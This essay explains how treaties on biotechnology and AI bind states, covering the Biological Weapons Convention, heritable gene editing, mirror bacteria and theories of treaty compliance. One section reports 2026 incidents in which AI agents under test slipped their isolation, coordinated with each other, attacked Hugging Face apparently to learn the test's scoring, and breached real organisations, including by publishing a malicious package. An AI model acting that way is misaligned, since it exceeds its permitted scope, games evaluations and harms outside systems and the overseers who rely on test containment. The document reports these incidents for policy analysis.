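# International treaties on biotechnology and AI: can they be enforced, and by whom?

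## Background: the two technologies and the treaties that now cover them

Under international treaties on biotechnology and artificial intelligence, governments accept legal limits on what people in their countries may do with living organisms or certain computer systems. The best known, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), dates from 1972 and bans germ weapons. Later treaties cover trade in genetically modified organisms, genetics in medicine and, most recently, AI. Nearly all of them leave each government to apply the rules at home, and researchers have long disagreed about whether that is enough.

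### The two technologies

Biogenetics is the reading, editing and building of genetic material. Laboratories read DNA with sequencing machines. They edit it with tools such as CRISPR, a molecular system that cuts DNA at a chosen spot, where the sequence changes as the cell repairs the cut. Customers can now order DNA by sending a sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. Most gene editing in medicine changes cells in one patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable gene editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so the change can pass to later generations.

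Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a legal file and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Companies make such systems by training a very large statistical model on text, images and computer code, which takes months and large numbers of specialised chips. Few firms can afford this, and most of them are in the United States and China. But the finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy can run it on far less equipment than it took to train.

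Both technologies are dual use, meaning they can be used for peaceful or harmful ends, often with the same equipment. They have also begun to overlap. In August 2026, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the BWC, told delegates of recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He saw both medical opportunities and new security problems in this work, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the talks.

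A government can regulate most dangerous products alone, but not when the harm may come from a country whose laws it does not write. COVID-19 showed how fast a disease crosses borders. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for governments that have yet to join, describes biological weapons as "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with other weapons of mass destruction. An AI service in one country can likewise answer users in almost any other. Rivalry also makes it hard to act alone, because a government that restrains its own laboratories or companies may fear that another will pull ahead. Under a treaty, each government accepts limits in exchange for the others doing the same, which is attractive only if each has some reason to believe the others will comply.

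### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Negotiators settle a text and open it for signature. A government that signs declares its support. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules on treaties, also requires that government not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The treaty's own obligations apply only after ratification, the formal act of acceptance, for which many constitutions require a vote in parliament. To become a party to the BWC, the government then deposits a signed document with Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which keep the treaty's records. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, with the same legal effect.

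Decades can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The Dutch Treaty Database's public register, *Convention on the prohibition of the development, production and stockpiling bacteriological (biological)...*, shows that Tanzania signed the BWC in August 1972 and ratified it in August 2019. Egypt signed on the day the treaty opened, 10 April 1972, and has never ratified it. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since UNODA estimates Egypt's share of the treaty's running costs at $2,954 and Djibouti's at $21.

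Ratification has no full effect until the treaty enters into force, which happens when it reaches a threshold that the negotiators write into the text. The BWC needed 22 ratifications, including those of the three record-keeping governments. It took effect on 26 March 1975, when all three deposited theirs.

A state can also limit what it accepts by making a reservation, a statement on joining that excludes or alters some provision for that state. When Moldova joined the BWC in 2005, it said it would apply the treaty only on territory its authorities effectively control. Some treaties forbid reservations. Most treaties allow withdrawal. A BWC party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

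The UN Security Council is an important exception to the rule of consent, because it can impose duties on every UN member. Its resolution 1540 (2004) obliges states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, whether or not those states have joined the treaties on such weapons.

Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and pledges that set out what states should do without legally binding them. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged the risks of frontier AI and promised to cooperate. Soft law is quicker to agree because a government that ignores it may be embarrassed but breaks no law. Governments sometimes begin drafting before they have decided whether the text will be binding. In November 2026 they gave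 an expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The group is also to recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Even a binding treaty places its duties on states, so a laboratory or a company cannot breach the BWC. Article IV therefore requires each party to take whatever national measures it needs to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. A prosecutor needs a statute that names the offence and fixes the penalty. In some countries a treaty becomes part of domestic law on ratification, but UNODA advises that all parties need implementing laws because the BWC has no provisions that apply automatically.

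The newest of these treaties, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires each party to declare whether it will apply the main obligations to private firms or address the risks from those firms by other suitable measures. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The declarations so far differ, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the obligations to private firms directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

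### Five terms, and a block of flats

Suppose that the households in a block of flats, afraid of fire, agree that nobody will keep gas cylinders indoors.

- Compliance is behaviour that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. A household without a cylinder complies even if it only ever cooked on electricity.
- Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties comply, as when somebody looks into the kitchens or asks the gas supplier for its delivery list.
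- Enforcement is making violation costly enough to deter it, or stopping it once it comes to light: the neighbours fine the offender or carry the cylinder out.
- National compliance is the arrangement in which each party writes, applies and polices the rules on its own territory. In the building, each household searches its own kitchen and deals with its own members.
- Global enforcement is the arrangement in which an international body, or states acting together under the treaty, detects and answers violations. Here a residents' committee holds the keys, inspects every flat and collects the fines.

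A household that never joined the agreement owes its neighbours nothing under it, and its cylinder can still burn down the building.

### The main instruments

Four treaties come closest to covering the two technologies. The Cartagena Protocol supplements the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. The Oviedo Convention and the AI convention are both Council of Europe treaties.

| Instrument | What it requires | States bound, autumn 2026 | Who checks | What follows a breach |
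|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them | 189 | Each party polices itself; parties exchange yearly declarations | Consultation between parties, then a complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) | Obtain the importing country's informed agreement before first shipping a living modified organism for release into the environment | More than 170 parties, counting the EU | Each party, through periodic reports; a compliance committee reviews difficulties | Advice and assistance, then a formal caution or publication of the case |
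| Oviedo Convention on biomedicine (1997) | Obtain consent to medical interventions; make no genetic change that aims to alter a person's descendants | About 30, all members of the Council of Europe | Each party; the Council's secretary general may ask how national law applies the convention | Penalties and compensation under national law |
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law; manage risks; provide remedies | None: not in force | Once in force, each party, with reports to a conference of the parties | National remedies, and negotiation between parties |

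Nearly every country has joined the BWC. Four have signed but not ratified it (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria), and four have done neither (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel). *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts the number of parties at 190, but UNODA and the treaty's secretariat both give 189.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no international organisation to implement it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). The unit has four staff, who support meetings and handle the yearly declarations. A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a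 Council decision to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. A complaint against one of those five, or against a close ally, could therefore be blocked before anyone had looked at the evidence. Talks on strengthening the treaty, which include verification, resume on 7 December 2026.

Counts of member countries are also misleading because they don't show which countries stayed out. The Cartagena Protocol has wide membership, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large growers of genetically modified crops, are not parties. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed the Oviedo Convention.

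The AI convention does not yet bind anyone, although it is written as a binding treaty and news reports often present it as the first on AI. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force. According to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, an article by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months later. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. At least four more are needed, including at least three from Council members. The United States has signed but not ratified. China has not signed, though the convention is open to countries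 outside Europe.

### What no global treaty yet requires

No treaty in force worldwide obliges a state to test, limit or report on frontier AI systems. The AI convention would not change that even with its five ratifications, because it deals with rights and sets no limit on what a system may be able to do. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported when the convention was adopted that parties would have to, for instance, keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and meet transparency requirements such as labelling AI-generated content. The convention leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and for the most part does not cover research on unreleased systems.

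In a resolution of August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which makes binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and others to compare approaches. The General Assembly scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

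Military AI is instead the responsibility of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the November 2026 talks took place. The month before, 163 states had called in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations failed, and activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The parties now have until 2028 to produce a text.

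Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention expressly bans heritable gene editing, but only about 30 European states have accepted the convention. The BWC forbids hostile uses, so it would not apply to a clinic that edits an embryo in the hope of a healthier child. The Cartagena Protocol covers modified organisms that cross borders, such as seeds. Countries outside the Oviedo Convention rely on national law, if they have passed any, and soft law such as UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A court later sent him to prison under Chinese law. China had not joined the Oviedo Convention, and no other treaty obliged it to stop him.

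## Misuse and self-harm: what a treaty would have to prevent

The couples in He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment wanted children resistant to HIV. They did not mean to hurt anyone, whereas someone who builds a germ weapon does. A treaty can forbid both activities, but it has to influence very different people in each case.

### Intended harm, unintended harm and damage next door

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to harm others. Self-harm, in the context of treaties, is harm that a society, or humanity as a whole, unintentionally causes itself by using a technology.

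Ordinary cross-border damage is different again. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and timber in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and set limits on the smelter's emissions. The smelter gained at the farmers' expense, so the farmers' government had good reason to complain. When a society harms itself, the people who would have to complain are often those who hope to benefit.

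A ban on misuse is aimed at people who intend harm, and the authorities must deter or stop them, usually with the help of almost everyone else. A ban on self-harm restrains doctors, patients, researchers and companies who expect to gain from the activity and may doubt that it is dangerous. Punishment should deter them quite well, since they have licences and careers to lose, but it is hard to get governments to threaten it. Governments first have to agree that the activity is harmful, often before anyone has been hurt, and some will want the medical or commercial benefits for themselves.

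A state weapons programme is the clearest case of misuse. Two scientists write in the online magazine Think Global Health that the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa both worked on biological weapons in secret after the international ban of the 1970s. Other governments already accepted that such weapons were harmful, but they needed to know whether anyone was making them. A weapon can also harm the society that makes it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

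### Heritable gene editing: protecting a species or its patients

Three American health lawyers, Annas, Andrews and Isasi, made the best-known case for a treaty on self-harm through genetics in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), where they drafted a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Each party would have to take all reasonable action, including passing criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying a deliberate inheritable change. Parties would also have to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and could make no reservations to the treaty.

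The lawyers argue that changing a defining feature of the human species concerns everyone, so no scientist or company may do it without the consent of a body that represents everyone. They see the United Nations as the only current candidate. They also think that people who want to alter embryos should have to show that the benefits are likely to exceed the harm, and that the law can put this burden of proof on them only by banning the practice first. National bans would not be enough, because scientists and laboratories can move abroad.

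Annas and colleagues give several reasons to expect harm. The first attempts would be dangerous experiments on children, with effects that may always be unpredictable, and they consider this enough to justify the treaty. Their most distinctive argument is that success would also be dangerous. Parents would seek "better" children, and in time a new human species or subspecies would emerge. Its members might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might attack first out of fear. Annas and colleagues therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction and the unaccountable genetic engineer a potential bioterrorist. Calling the engineer a potential bioterrorist treats self-harm as misuse, although the engineer intends no harm.

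The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answered that governments can regulate biological weapons strictly and still allow medical uses of genetics, including inheritable ones. Bostrom also doubted that two separate species would form, and expected a continuum of people with different modifications. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10%, and that laws and institutions are among the reasons they don't. The genocide argument seems the weakest part of the case for the treaty. It holds only if editing works, spreads widely, divides humanity into distinct groups and then leads to war, and there is little evidence for any of the later steps.

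Other critics ask what the treaty would preserve. *Is selecting better than modifying?* (v. Hammerstein, Eggel and Biller-Andorno, 2019) argues that there is no single human genome. An average person's genome differs from the standard reference in 4.1 to 5 million places. Replacing a disease-causing variant with a healthy one that other people already carry adds nothing new to the human gene pool.

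A ban on germline editing also disadvantages some patients. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test several embryos and implant an unaffected one. But if both parents have two copies of the variant that causes cystic fibrosis, every embryo will have the disease. In about 19% of cases, in vitro fertilisation produces only one viable embryo, so there is no alternative to choose. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* recounts that a US presidential commission warned in 1982 of "depriving humanity of the great benefits genetic engineering may bring". Not everyone regards such editing as a benefit. *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* cites research showing that some people are distressed by the suggestion that the problem to be solved is disability itself, not discrimination.

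But v. Hammerstein and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that editing will become as safe as embryo selection. They too would delay editing until laws prevent its use for enhancement. Their reply therefore weakens the argument about the species but not the argument about safety. The safety argument supports a ban that lasts until the evidence changes. In 2002, a US National Research Council panel recommended such a ban on reproductive cloning, with a scientific review within five years. The draft convention includes no such review.

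States have struggled to agree on even the easier half of this treaty, a ban on cloning babies. Governments widely condemned the practice, and France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it. But in November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). A major dispute was whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. Gene editing adds a commercial temptation. Gregory Stock, a supporter of inheritable modification whom Annas and colleagues cite, argued that any country could profit by leaving such a treaty and capturing the market.

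### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It cannot evolve from existing life, and nobody can yet build one, but some laboratories had begun early work towards it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, called for such organisms never to be made unless compelling evidence showed that they were safe. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of these defences in humans, animals and plants.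 The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, so the bacteria might spread through the environment like an invasive species and cause lethal infections.

Some of this rests on experiments, such as those showing that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. No mirror organism exists, so scientists can only infer how a whole one would behave, and they call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". British scientific advisers have noted that the reversed structure might make it harder for the bacterium to infect normal cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news.

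A mirror bacterium would create an opportunity for misuse, as well as a risk of self-harm by researchers who were curious or hoped to manufacture long-lasting drugs. A laboratory could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues warn that removing this safeguard would be comparatively easy once the organism exists. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the research organisation RAND expects in a 2026 report that some people might build mirror life because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk, and others because they mistake it for a controllable weapon.

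The response has been unusually quick. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. Two scientists who had helped write the original warning said in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped. The Sloan Foundation, an American research funder, has said it will not support attempts to make mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the risks. No treaty has followed. The BWC would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but a laboratory that wanted one to make drugs could claim a peaceful purpose.

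Scientists have probably found it easier to refrain from making mirror organisms because few people stood to lose much. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, and the 2024 proposal would not restrict most of that work. A couple who both have cystic fibrosis have no comparable alternative to embryo editing if they want a genetically related child without the disease.

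### AI agents that broke out of their tests

The AI incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

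Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These attacks were closer to self-harm than to misuse, because nobody at either company is known to have wanted them. They were unintended harm from tests that the companies expected to be useful. They also caused some ordinary cross-border damage, since at least one of the year's break-ins reached a system abroad. To the owner of a breached system, they still look like misuse, because the agents used a burglar's methods. Threatening the agents with prison would make no sense, so a rule would have to bind the developers, for instance by requiring them to isolate tests properly and report failures.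 A criminal who directed the same agents at a hospital would be committing misuse, and the police would need to find that person.

### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

A second way to sort dangerous technologies is by how many people could cause the disaster and why they would do it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom proposed that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

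Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis assumes a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability under these conditions.

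| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Mirror bacteria, if building them became routine |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have incentives to do it or risk it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | A state weapons programme; AI developers in a race |
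| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than expected | Heritable gene editing, if it divided the species |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people who are well coordinated still decide to use it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Mirror bacteria before anyone had studied the danger |

None of the four cases has come close to Bostrom's threshold. Heritable editing fits worst, because a botched edit harms a child and perhaps that child's descendants. It would endanger civilisation only if the disputed argument about a new species were right. Bostrom extends Type 2a to actors who accept a risk for everyone because they fear a rival will get ahead. The AI incidents fit that type only as a warning of something larger.

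The Type 1 risk depends on how many people would cause mass destruction if it were easy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving that number would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose it could require anywhere from one to 10,000, with each of the four powers of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7.5% of the range. Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by perhaps 5% or 10%. Deterrence and persuasion are therefore poor defences against Type 1, and restricting materials works only while those materials are scarce.

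Type 2b involves ordinary people who need not wish anyone ill. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into a slightly harmful act.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's types of vulnerability are still useful to a treaty writer who shares those doubts, because they separate the dangers individuals pose from those posed by governments and large organisations.

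### How much AI helps a would-be misuser

Whether AI is moving biology towards Type 1 is partly an empirical question, and there is one randomised laboratory trial on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI chatbots, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

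These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completing the sequence. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A later pooled analysis estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or the more capable systems released since.

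No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product. If it is right, AI may help states and organised groups before it does much for a lone beginner.

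### Where a promise between states is enough

A treaty works most directly when a government is the one that would do the harm. A state that gives up biological weapons can order its own laboratories to stop. It may not do so, but the treaty at least binds the party that makes the decision. Policing individuals more closely would not help with this danger because, as Bostrom notes, a state with perfect control over what happens inside its borders may still have strong incentives to do something destructive itself.

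States can also make useful promises about activities that need a lot of money, a licence or a large organisation. Frontier AI qualifies for now, because only a few companies train the systems and governments know where to find them. Heritable gene editing also qualifies, because it needs a fertility clinic. Patients can travel, so a ban on editing would need nearly every country with capable clinics to join. Those countries would first have to agree whether the ban was meant to protect children from unsafe experiments or the human species from genetic change.

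A treaty between states cannot directly restrain a small group that needs no government's money or permission. States can only promise each other to police such people at home. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* similarly calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, alongside global rules. A finished AI model presents the same problem once copies are in circulation.

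Building the first mirror bacterium would take large investments and major technical advances, probably over at least a decade, so governments and funders can still prevent it by refusing to fund or permit the work. If somebody succeeds and publishes the method, later attempts will be cheaper, and each state will have to monitor many more people.

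## Compliance and effectiveness: do treaties change what states do?

States generally obey the treaties they join, and even researchers who doubt that treaties achieve much accept this. But a state can obey a treaty without changing anything it does, so a high rate of compliance doesn't by itself show that treaties on biotechnology or AI would be effective.

### Full compliance with no effect

A treaty's effectiveness is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, so states can comply with a treaty that has no effect. Suppose a group of states releases 98 tonnes of a pollutant each year and would go on doing so. If they sign a treaty that caps releases at 98 tonnes, they all comply without changing anything. If the treaty instead caps releases at 50 tonnes and they cut theirs to 60, they breach it every year but release 38 tonnes less than they would have. A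 recession can also produce compliance by closing the factories that a treaty was supposed to clean up.

| Treaty | Cap | Releases without the treaty | Releases with it | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at the existing level | 98 | 98 | 98 | Full | None |
| Strict cap, partly obeyed | 50 | 98 | 60 | In breach by 10 | 38 fewer |
| Moderate cap, then a recession | 80 | 70 | 70 | Full | None |

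An investigator can measure compliance by comparing states' behaviour with the rule, but measuring effectiveness also requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch limits at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, writes that compliance was nearly perfect as a result, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures and may have far exceeded its quotas. Raustiala also notes that economic collapse coincidentally brought the former Soviet states into compliance with many environmental treaties.

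The BWC raises the same difficulty. Most of its parties are not known to have ever wanted biological weapons and would probably forgo them even without the treaty. The treaty could still be very valuable if it stopped two or three governments that were tempted, but counting compliant parties would not identify them.

### The case for help over punishment

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties in deliberate defiance. Political scientists call this the managerial school because its members see a breach as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

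Members of this school trace most breaches to a few ordinary causes. Two governments may, in good faith, read a vaguely worded duty differently. A poor government may lack the money or staff to do what it promised. Social and economic changes may be beyond a government's control, or take longer than the treaty's deadlines assumed. Some of this plainly applies to biotechnology. A party to the Cartagena Protocol will struggle to comply, however willing it is, if it lacks people who can assess the risks of a modified seed.

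The remedies that follow from these causes are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Openness is supposed to deter even a government that is considering cheating, because cheating is worth less if others are likely to find out.

Managerial writers also object to punishment on practical grounds. A state that retaliates by breaking the same treaty also hurts the parties that kept it. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak countries, so they look unfair. Retaliation can also start a long exchange of reprisals over a minor violation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) set out these objections in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* before disagreeing with them.

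These are good reasons to offer help first. Help also tests whether incapacity caused the breach, because if the state still does not comply after receiving the lawyers and the money, the cause was probably something else. The managerial school has a harder time saying what to do in that case.

### Why deeper treaties need stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues, the best-known members of what political scientists often call the enforcement school, accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare, but they reject the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary.

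They compare the problem to judging school orchestras. A school board member finds that the orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those in a rival district, despite holding 75% fewer rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break. The treaties that exist are therefore mostly ones states can keep without much enforcement.

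Depth, the equivalent of musical difficulty, is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the earlier example, a cap of 98 has no depth, and a cap of 50 has a depth of 48. Depth is different from effectiveness, which is what the treaty achieves.

Depth matters in a prisoners' dilemma, where each state would like the others to show restraint while it cheats. Not every treaty creates this dilemma. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that states gain nothing by breaking agreed rules for bank transfers or emergencies at sea, so enforcement hardly matters there.

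To show what happens when cheating does pay, Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other stops observing the treaty for a fixed number of periods, and both lose its benefits. Cheating does not pay as long as

gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here n is the number of periods the punishment lasts, and d is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for a two-period punishment. It cannot exceed 19, however long the punishment lasts, because losses in the distant future count for very little today.

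As tariff cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model, a punishment of two periods is enough to support a 5% cut, while permanent punishment can support a cut of at most about 37%. These figures depend on the preferences that Downs and colleagues assumed for their hypothetical countries, so they shouldn't be applied to real treaties. The general result is more robust. If the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit, a deeper treaty needs a harsher punishment, and some treaties are too deep for any punishment of this kind to sustain.

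The punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it. That benefit may be larger or smaller than the harm to others. The punishment need not copy the violation. States would not respond to illegal pollution by polluting more, but they can fine the violator, withhold a loan or exclude it from another agreement.

If Downs and colleagues are right, governments that dislike punishing each other will write shallow treaties. Compliance will then be high and enforcement rare, which is what the managerial school observed.

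### The test against arms, trade and oil

Downs and colleagues predicted from this argument that deep treaties without enforcement would be rare and that many treaty breaches would be deliberate.

The arms agreements of the 1970s fit the first prediction. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what the United States and the Soviet Union had built or were building, but let both add submarine missiles. The second agreement would have let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The researchers also call the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shallow, arguing that most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

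Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a trade dispute could veto a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes against it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without stronger enforcement. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so from December 2019 a losing state could stall a ruling by appealing to a body with too few judges to hear the case.

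The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are the hardest evidence for the enforcement school to explain. The first strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40% and had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the old Soviet arms programme is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because the political system behind it had vanished. That is reasonable for START, which the two sides signed in July 1991, but less convincing for the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, which they signed in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Governments can apparently reach deep agreements without formal enforcement when they change their minds about what they want.

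The evidence better supports the second prediction, that states break treaties by choice rather than because they are unable to comply. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%. Naval powers were able to weigh their own ships, so inability doesn't explain these excesses. Eleven international fisheries commissions also had a poor record, and the main violators were often rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little point in restraining them while others overfished.

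Both schools cite the treaty rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil ships discharged at sea, with little success, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Managerial writers emphasise transparency, because an inspector can check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The two explanations are compatible, because a port must be able to identify violators before it can detain them.

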